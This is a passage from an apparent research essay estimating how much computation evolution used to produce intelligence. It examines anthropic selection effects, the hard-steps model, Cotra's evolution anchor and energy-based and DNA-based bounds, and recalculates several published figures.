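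Experience saves time by making useful programs shorter to describe. A programmer with a library of routines can write a new program in a few lines, and a solver that has seen related problems can build a solution from familiar parts. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic mutual information between the past data and the solution, which is the number of bits the data save in describing the solution. The largest possible speed-up therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits saved. If a solution takes 400 bits to describe from scratch and past data supply 360 of them, the search only has to find the other 40. The factor falls from about 10^120 to about 10^12.

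The data must contain enough information to supply those bits. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data. A learner soon runs out of things to learn from a very simple source, and it would gain nothing from data drawn from the universal prior itself. Achille and Soatto take the steady improvement of language models with more training data as a sign that human-made data is far from this limit.

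Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with ample computation and no penalty for taking a long time can solve checkable tasks by brute force and learn nothing that helps with the next one. They call such systems "savants" and therefore recommend measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or compute, which the Legg-Hutter score leaves out.

The result also implies that a solver that finds in 10^12 steps what a blind search would find in 10^120 must have obtained about 360 bits of relevant information. Those bits might come from human-written text, the system's own earlier trials, or a long process of selection that kept what worked.

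## What Earth's history shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Evolution is the one brute-force route that has produced intelligence, but our only example comes from the planet where we ourselves evolved. If intelligence evolved here only through extraordinary luck, simulating evolution on a computer would probably fail to produce it again, even with as much computation as evolution used.

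Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypothetical worlds. In Non-hard Intelligence, algorithms for intelligence are simple and plentiful, so human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, these algorithms are so rare that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 such planets.

Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe that. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and "intelligence evolved on our planet" has a probability of 1 under both.

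*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises two papers in which Whitmire disputes the same reasoning about the origin of life. Any fact that people already know has a probability of 1 for them, so a strict version of the rule would stop known facts from ever supporting a theory. Whitmire instead asks how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, and by that standard its appearance favours the view that life starts easily. But this answer would need someone to have chosen Earth before knowing what would happen there, and nobody did. We are discussing Earth because we live on it, so it had to be a planet where life began.

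### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up, cannot see the other rooms, and discovers that her room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

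Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should treat herself as a random draw from her reference class, the group of observers she counts herself among. Before she sees her number, she should think heads and tails equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so seeing a low number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), existing is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. A hundred times as many people exist if the coin lands tails, so she should start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Her low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

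| | Chance of heads before seeing the number | Chance of heads after seeing a low number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, human existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Earth's history is better evidence about traits that observers don't need, such as echolocation. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

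SIA favours the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve. The non-hard case contains about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so its odds against the hard case go up by that factor. Even if the biological evidence made the hard case 10^24 times as likely, the non-hard case would still be favoured by a factor of 10^976.

SIA counts only observers who see what we see, which is a planet 4.5 billion years old and a sky without visible aliens, so it does not imply that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on such an old planet. Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilisations might run conscious simulations of people like us. In that case, once such civilisations are common enough to claim most available resources, making them more common adds few observers. On their analysis, SIA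 allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but rules out anything like the hard case.

Many people distrust such a strong conclusion based on almost no biology. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blamed this on careless use of infinity, not on SIA. But finite numbers cause similar trouble. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical theory on which every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". SIA would make this absurd theory very hard to reject.

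People who accept SIA anyway can grant that intelligence is reasonably easy to evolve and move on to how much computation simulating evolution would take. Everyone else has to look at the details of Earth's history.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or in animals outside the human line. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how hard that ability is to evolve.

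The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The lineage of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

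These cases rule out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. If complex learning or tool use needed a one-in-a-billion accident, several lineages on one planet would not have evolved it. As Shulman and Bostrom argue, ruling out each such possibility should lower the total probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

The lineages may still have inherited the same lucky feature from a common ancestor. Human, octopus and fly eyes are built very differently, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and regulatory genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of that ancestor may have made large brains possible. The lucky feature may also have been its nervous system, since nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, according to Shulman and Bostrom. They think it somewhat plausible that neurons involve a hidden design difficulty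 of this kind, though computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well.

Octopus or crow intelligence might also be a kind that cannot evolve into general reasoning. A chess program beats every human at chess, but its methods do not extend to general reasoning. An animal brain could be similarly limited without its behaviour showing it.

No second lineage has reached human level, so the largest gap in the evidence is between these animals and people. But the lack of a second lineage is weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents a second from doing so, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the step is easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution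 of intelligent life*, add that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other animals, and that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives.

Language is the best candidate for an exception. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, look for steps at which a code and the machinery that interprets it had to appear together. The genetic code is the clearest example, because cells need certain molecules to read their genes, and the genes contain the instructions for making those molecules. They identify one other such step, symbolic language, and use game theory to argue that evolution can take either step only along a narrow path, though they present this as a conjecture. If it is right, language is hard to evolve, and octopuses and crows provide no evidence about that step. The difficulty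 would be a bigger problem for a rerun of evolution, which has to produce language from nothing, than for a system that learns from human text.

### Picking locks against the clock

The dates of the major steps are a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the total time the Sun will keep Earth habitable. On current estimates, complex life has roughly a billion years left, so humans appeared after about 80% of the available time. Carter saw no reason for evolution and the aging of stars to have similar timescales. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared early. If it typically takes far longer than a star allows, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

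Carter explained the delay with a small number of "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compares them to locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. People hear only about the attempts that succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so it is impossible to tell from the times which was the 100-hour lock. A lock that takes a million years on average would look the same, because a successful attempt has to open it within the hour.

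The mathematics is short. The chance of completing one hard step in the time available is roughly proportional to that time, so the chance of completing n of them in sequence by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that finish all n steps within their habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is

```
(t / T)^n
```

If a planet completes all n hard steps within a window of length T, the average time left over is T/(n + 1), regardless of how difficult each step is. This is also the average length of each hard step. If T is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the best simple estimate is four hard steps. With seven, 21% (0.8^7) of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With a hundred, about two in ten billion would.

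This supports the evolutionary argument, because it makes a long chain of lucky accidents very unlikely. But the same cancellation means that the dates put no upper limit on how hard each of the few steps was, so even a step with a chance of 1 in 10^1000 would be consistent with them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned the argument into a Bayesian calculation covering four transitions: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Their prior for the average time each transition takes gave equal probability to every order of magnitude between about five minutes and 10^19 years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the selection effect. The probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of completing all four transitions fell from 18% to 0.03%, and the probability that its chance is below 1 in 10^24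 rose from 29% to 89%.

The second result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates are evidence against very fast transitions but don't distinguish slow ones from astronomically slow ones, so the upper limit of 10^19 years largely determines how rare intelligence appears. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that the conclusion would reverse, with an even chance that intelligence arises on more than 10% of Earth-like planets, if the upper limit for each of the four steps were about four billion years. They consider a limit that low unreasonable because some steps may have needed a rare combination of many separate changes. Accepting SIA would also reverse the result.

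### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues explain the dates without hard steps by proposing that each stage had to wait until the environment allowed it. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of the planet's history. Fire in the open air needs about 88% of today's level. Humans may therefore have evolved fairly soon after it became possible.

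An evolutionary step is usually judged hard because it seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues also doubt this evidence. Traces of other occurrences may have disappeared. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into structures for photosynthesis only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it independently around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. A successful innovation can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any newcomers that had not yet got the chemistry right.

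Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any single step might have waited for the right conditions, but thinks this leaves two facts unexplained. The first is that the steps are regularly spaced. Mills and colleagues themselves calculate that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the habitable time left is about as long. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, whereas environmental changes would produce it only by coincidence. The second is that we see no other civilisations. According to Inference's *A Lonely Universe* (2022), two-thirds of known Earth-like planets are older than Earth, by two billion years on average. If intelligence arises easily, some obstacle must usually stop civilisations from spreading visibly. Mills and colleagues reply that people have searched too little of the sky for the lack of evidence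 to be surprising.

Neither side has settled the matter. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen and for vertebrates to reach land. This made faster rates more likely, but over 60% of the probability still fell on chances below 1 in 10^12.

The dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right, part of Earth's history was a wait for oxygen that engineers can skip. If Hanson is right, most of the usual hard steps are still irrelevant to a rerun that starts with nervous systems. Of the five popular candidates, the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and animal multicellularity came before nervous systems, and only the evolution of humans came after.

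### Multiplying by the planets that failed

If one planet in N produces intelligence, simulating whole planets one after another takes N attempts on average to produce it. An estimate based on Earth alone covers only the successful attempt, so it is too low by a factor of N. In the hard case, where N is 10^1000, no conceivable computer could run enough simulations.

The forecaster Ege Erdil raised this problem for Cotra's evolution anchor in the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. In the most useful reply, the AI researcher John Schulman argued that running N separate searches and keeping the best is much less effective than running one search N times as long, because a longer search keeps each step it has completed.

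Suppose intelligence needs six hard steps, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening during a planet's habitable lifetime. If the steps are independent, the chance that one planet completes all six is about 1 in 10^20. If every attempt starts from scratch, a success takes around 10^20 attempts. A single simulation that never becomes uninhabitable would need about 2,000 lifetimes for each step, or 12,000 in total. Moravec's designer saves effort in the same way by building in stages.

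*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes how Erdil combined Schulman's point with a model by Hanson. In the model's median scenario, one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands visibly through space, after about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows with time t as t^n, so making up for a factor of 10^20 takes about 10^(20/n) times as long. This is roughly 50 times as long for twelve steps, 2,000 times for six and five million times for three. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure from 10^41 to at most 10^47 FLOP.

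The figure of 10^20 comes from the absence of visible aliens, not from biology. It is too high for this purpose if many civilisations evolve but never expand, or if most of the difficulty lies in the origin of life, which a simulation can skip. It could also be far too low. Erdil pointed out that N has no upper limit in an infinite universe, so even a correction that grows very slowly with N would have no upper limit.

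One commenter asked whether evolution on Earth might just as easily have been unlucky, which would increase the uncertainty but leave the average estimate unchanged. Erdil answered that seeing no sign of alien civilizations suggests good luck at some stage, and that the effect on the estimate depends on whether the luck came before or after the point where AI developers start.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. If general intelligence depends on abilities that appeared within the last ten million years, those abilities evolved much too quickly to be a hard step, which should take hundreds of millions of years. A step that short would be typical only if there were around a hundred hard steps, and Earth's remaining habitable time makes that very unlikely.

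This argument is reasonable if the step could begin only once apes existed. But if other animals could have taken it too, evolution may have had hundreds of millions of years of chances before one lineage succeeded, and the step would only look fast. Shulman and Bostrom draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) shows that hard steps cluster towards the present if disasters can undo them and harm complex life more than simple life. The last 500 million years might then contain hard steps that nobody has recognised.

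A longer run also does not help with what Hanson calls "try-once" steps, where a system settles into one state and stays there. For example, Shulman and Bostrom describe how the first kind of nervous system to evolve might fill every niche and keep out better designs. If most such designs can never support human-level intelligence, most planets fail however long they last, and the dates on the successful planets look normal. Engineers could save the simulation just before that point and retry from there instead of repeating the whole history. But unless they had an early test for which designs could scale up, they would have to run each attempt most of the way to find out.

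## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

Erdil's correction for failed planets multiplies a rough starting estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Animals and cells don't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure the computation evolution did. Researchers choose something that living things do (running nervous systems, using energy or copying DNA), estimate how much of it has happened, and convert the amount into FLOP where they can. Published totals run from about 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how detailed a model of a neuron has to be.

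### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems because engineers can skip much of what evolution did earlier. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to recreate the molecules that supply cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom also count neurons instead of animals, because a search would have to simulate each candidate's brain.

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which dominate animal biomass on land. About 10^19 insects are alive today. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To deliberately err on the high side, they assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and other animals, for a total of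 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons altogether.

Newer counts support the estimated number of animals better than the estimated number of neurons. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* cites Rosenberg and colleagues' (2023) estimate of about 10^19 arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) in the world's soil, including 5 × 10^16 ants. At 250,000 neurons each, those ants have about 10^22 in total. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that ants make up 15% to 20% of animal biomass on land. If other land animals have about as many neurons for their weight as ants do, the total on land is closer to 10^23 than to 10^24.

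Shulman and Bostrom then assume that 10^25 neurons were active for a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds. This is also on the high side, since nervous systems are younger than that. The remaining input is the number of operations per second needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on the model:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total for 10^25 neurons over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
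| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically | 1.2 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the speed a computer would need to finish the whole simulation in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so they multiply 10^25 neurons by 10^9 and by the FLOP/s needed for each neuron. The most detailed neuron model gives about 10^44 FLOP/s, the top of their published range. The least demanding model gives 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s, but the bottom of their published range is 10^31. That rate would allow each neuron only one operation every thousand seconds, which fits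 none of the models they list. They may have subtracted the reduction from using abstract models twice.

Their claim that a rerun would stay out of reach even after a century of Moore's law still holds once the error is corrected. They assume computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years, which over a century would take the K computer from 10^16 to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just reach the published low end, making the claim wrong for the models that need the least computation, but it falls short of the corrected low end by a factor of a thousand.

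The published rates total 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over a one-year run. The corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. These totals do not depend on how long the simulation takes, since a ten-year run needs a tenth of the speed.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor is one of several benchmarks from biology that Cotra used. It is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, and it has three inputs:

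- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time that animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.
- **Animals alive at once.** Cotra uses 10^21, the middle of an estimate of 10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
- **Computation per animal.** Cotra assumes 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

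```
10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP
```

Cotra treats the average animal as a nematode after comparing nematodes with humans. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^21 nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But for almost all of evolutionary history there were far fewer people, or none, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar. The nematode count comes from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, whose author calls the figures amateur estimates. The count is probably about right, because soil alone holds roughly 4 × 10^20 nematodes.

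Comparing only worms and people leaves out insects. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure is equivalent to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as all the nematodes. Including insects would raise the anchor to about 4 × 10^41 FLOP, a small change by the standards of these estimates.

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is about a third of the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but their inputs differ much more than their results. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons (10^25, against Cotra's 3 × 10^23), while their least demanding neuron model uses about a thirtieth as many operations per second for each neuron. These two differences cancel. The remaining factor of three comes from the length of time assumed, which is a billion years (about 3 × 10^16 seconds)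 for Shulman and Bostrom and 10^16 seconds for Cotra.

Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of the forecast's other benchmarks, and mentions two reasons it may be too low. It leaves out whatever evolved before true neurons and led to them. And for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra also thinks that developers could easily improve on natural selection, and leaves the figure at 10^41 partly so that the omissions and the possible savings offset each other. The forecast's probability distribution around 10^41 has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, because developers might need much more or much less computation than evolution used.

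Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals do that much computation every quarter of a second. Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar comparison with GPT-4, and say that anyone who took the figures literally would expect GPT-4 to achieve about as much as all the world's nematodes do in a second. GPT-4 can write essays and programs, so a FLOP in a training run must achieve far more of what people want from AI than a FLOP in a worm. The anchor can still be a fair estimate of how much computation evolution used, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much a better method would need.

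### Sunlight and the Landauer limit

A second approach starts from the energy available to life. Any computer that erases information has to give off some heat, and the smallest possible amount is called the Landauer limit. For one bit it is

```
E = k × T × ln 2
```

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, as *Bits per joule* calculates. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, and could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. In principle, a computer that could undo each of its steps would avoid it.

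In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil applied the limit to the whole planet. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates the same amount back to space. If all of that energy had gone into erasing bits at 300 kelvin for a billion years, the total would be

```
4 × 10^24 J per year × 3.5 × 10^20 bits per J × 10^9 years ≈ 10^54 bits erased
```

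Evolution cannot have come anywhere near this, so Erdil makes several reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list:

- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times as much energy as the Landauer limit requires.
- Only about one part in 100 to 1,000 of Earth's energy goes into evolution.

Together these divide the total by 10^8 to 10^11, which leaves 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Erdil settled on 10^45. (Erdil's own version starts from 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, and then divides by another 100 because Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer. The result is the same.)

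Only the limit of 10^54 erasures follows from physics. The reductions to 10^45 are guesses, so that figure is less certain than the word "ceiling" suggests. A commenter on Erdil's post objected to comparing floating-point operations or the work of a synapse with single-bit erasures, because both involve a great many simpler steps and moving signals along wires also takes energy. Erdil agreed that the limit is very loose, but replied that a loose bound is much easier to justify than a tight one for a physical process nobody understands well, and that 10^45 already allowed for the difference.

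Ahuja and Schmidt tried to replace some of the guesswork with the efficiency of the human body. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy Earth receives by the energy a person uses for each FLOP. One version includes all the energy a person gets from food, and the other includes only the energy the brain uses. They expect both versions to give upper bounds, because a person turns energy into computation more efficiently than the whole planet does. Earth reflects about 29% of sunlight and the atmosphere absorbs another 23%, so the ground and oceans absorb only about half. The published upper bounds are 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt concluded that they had narrowed the range.

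Repeating the calculation gives a different result. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate, spends 2 × 10^−14 joules on each FLOP. At that efficiency, one year of sunlight powers 2 × 10^38 FLOP and a billion years powers 2 × 10^47. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess for the brain version is 9 × 10^37, close to the figure for a single year. Their upper bound from the Landauer limit, 6 × 10^46, is also close to the 10^47 erasures that Erdil's calculation allows per year at 3 kelvin. Ahuja and Schmidt's results therefore seem to cover one year of sunlight instead of a billion. With the missing factor of 10^9, their upper bounds become 2 × 10^49 and 6 × 10^49 FLOP, far above Cotra's estimate. They published the work as a draft after a two-month part-time project and warned that it might not be fully checked.

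The brain's efficiency is still a useful check on Erdil's guesses. Erdil's reductions imply that a FLOP takes between 3 × 10^−15 and 3 × 10^−13 joules, and the brain's 2 × 10^−14 is near the middle of that range. But the brain's figure assumes a rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is uncertain too. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the highest of these equals the number of bits that 20 watts could erase per second at the Landauer limit. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a middle range of about 10^15 to 10^19, but in bits per second rather than FLOP/s.

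Energy limits also don't establish how much of the sunlight went into neural computation. At the brain's efficiency, the 10^25 FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate would take about 2 × 10^11 watts, less than two millionths of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That sunlight could easily have powered a thousand times more computation.

An energy ceiling also applies only to the computation that living things did themselves. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a natural process may take more energy than the process did. For example, the detailed neuron models give a total of 4 × 10^51 FLOP, which is more than sunlight could have powered at the brain's efficiency. That doesn't make the total wrong, because it measures the computation needed to simulate neurons in detail, not the computation the neurons did.

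### Copying DNA

Estimates based on neurons leave out most of life's history, since nervous systems appeared only in the last billion years. Mutation and selection act on DNA, which cells have copied from the start. A calculation by Mahoney, quoted by Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, counts the copies:

1. Earth has about 10^31 cells, mostly bacteria, with about 10^6 base pairs (letters of DNA) each. That makes 10^37 base pairs.
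2. A cell divides about once every 10^6 seconds, or every twelve days.
3. Three billion years is about 10^17 seconds, enough for 10^11 rounds of copying.
4. 10^37 × 10^11 = 10^48 copy operations.

Cells also copy stretches of DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins. Mahoney puts the total closer to 10^50 operations if those steps count.

The amount of DNA in the biosphere is fairly well established, but how actively cells use it is much less certain. Landenmark and colleagues (2015), whom Yampolskiy also quotes, estimate a lower bound of 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, give or take about two-thirds. Assuming that the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA typically works at 30 bases per second, they calculate that the biosphere would perform about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second if all its DNA were being copied at once. Over three billion years that would be around 10^56 operations, a million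 times Mahoney's larger figure.

This is an unrealistic theoretical maximum. Multiplying the number of bases by the enzyme's speed assumes that a separate enzyme starts from each base, but one enzyme covers dozens of bases. Cells also leave much of their DNA unread at any given time. In actively growing *E. coli* bacteria at body temperature, about a quarter of the genes are in use, and Landenmark and colleagues say they cannot reliably estimate the share for all life.

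The estimates of 10^48 copy operations for genetics and 10^41 FLOP for brains don't show that genetics needed ten million times more computation, because there is no fixed conversion between the two units. A base pair holds two bits, and a computer can copy a stored genome by moving data in memory, without any floating-point operations. Simulating the chemistry by which an enzyme attaches one base would take a vast number of them. A copy operation could therefore take anywhere from zero to a vast number of FLOP, depending on what the simulation has to reproduce.

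The two counts also measure different parts of an evolutionary search. Copying produces new candidates, while using a brain is part of testing them, which takes far more computation. Nearly all the copying took place in microbes, which were not selected for anything an engineer would recognise as thinking. Leaving it out could still matter if evolution solved important parts of the problem in early genomes. Shulman and Bostrom mention one such argument, by Baum, that the way genomes are organised is itself valuable to an evolutionary search. Even then, the computation needed to repeat that work would depend on how people represented genomes in the computer.

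Counting generations gives a much smaller number. Yampolskiy quotes Livnat and Papadimitriou, who estimate that there have been about 10^12 generations since life began and point out that a phone's processor performs more steps than that in an hour. Their figure counts successive steps along a line of descent, whereas the 10^48 copies also include copying that happened in parallel in other organisms. Both figures can therefore be right, but neither measures evolution's total computation in FLOP.

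### Why the results differ, and why some agree

| Estimate | Main inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons: Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for one year | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Neurons: the same inputs, recalculated | 10^25 neurons, 3 × 10^16 s, 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Nervous systems: Cotra | 10^21 animals, 10^16 s, 10^4 FLOP/s each | 10^41 FLOP |
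| Energy: Erdil | A billion years of sunlight, the Landauer limit and guessed losses | 10^45 FLOP (range 10^43 to 10^46) |
| Energy: Ahuja and Schmidt, body's efficiency | Sunlight and a person's food intake | At most 2 × 10^40 FLOP as published, 2 × 10^49 over a billion years |
| Energy: Ahuja and Schmidt, brain's efficiency | Sunlight and the brain's energy use | At most 6 × 10^40 FLOP as published, 6 × 10^49 over a billion years |
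| DNA: Mahoney | 10^37 base pairs copied 10^11 times | 10^48 copy operations, or 10^50 operations with RNA and proteins |
| DNA: Landenmark and colleagues | 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs at 30 bases per second | At most about 10^56 nucleotide operations over three billion years |

The level of detail in the neuron model accounts for ten orders of magnitude of the range in the estimates. The other inputs matter much less, since the number of neurons might be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the length of time by a factor of about three. More careful surveys of worms and insects would therefore hardly narrow the range. Knowing how much of a neuron's behaviour contributes to intelligence would narrow it more. If most of the detail only maintains the cell, simple models are enough and the total is close to 10^41 or 10^42 FLOP. If a single neuron does complicated calculations that the animal depends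 on, the total could be millions of times higher.

The decision to count every animal matters almost as much. Only a tiny fraction of all animals that have ever lived were ancestors of humans. If our ancestors had always had about 10^18 neurons in total, as humanity did before farming, they would account for only 3 × 10^34 FLOP under the model that needs the least computation. The usual reason for counting the other animals is that the lineage leading to humans could not be identified in advance, so the lineages that did not lead to humans were part of the search. These animals also shaped our ancestors' evolution as predators, prey and competitors.

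Several figures in the table are close to 10^41, but they don't independently confirm one another, because Cotra uses the same basic method as Shulman and Bostrom, multiplying the amount of nervous tissue by time and by operations per second. Their estimates agree only at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where the neuron model needs as little computation as Cotra's. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating a worm with 302 neurons would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s instead of 10^4, and Cotra's total would rise to 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

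Ahuja and Schmidt's figures are close to 10^41 only because they seem to leave out the factor of a billion. Even without that problem, they would be a weak check on Cotra's figure, since they depend on an estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s from the same source she used. Erdil's calculation is the most independent, because it starts from physics rather than a count of animals. But it gives only a rough upper limit, ten thousand times higher than Cotra's figure, and the true amount could be far lower than that limit.

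## What a rerun of evolution would cost in practice

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, and estimates of the resulting increase range from a negligible fraction to a factor of 10^19. But it could skip much of the selection for traits other than intelligence, which might lower the total by a factor of as much as 10^25.

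### Simulating the surroundings

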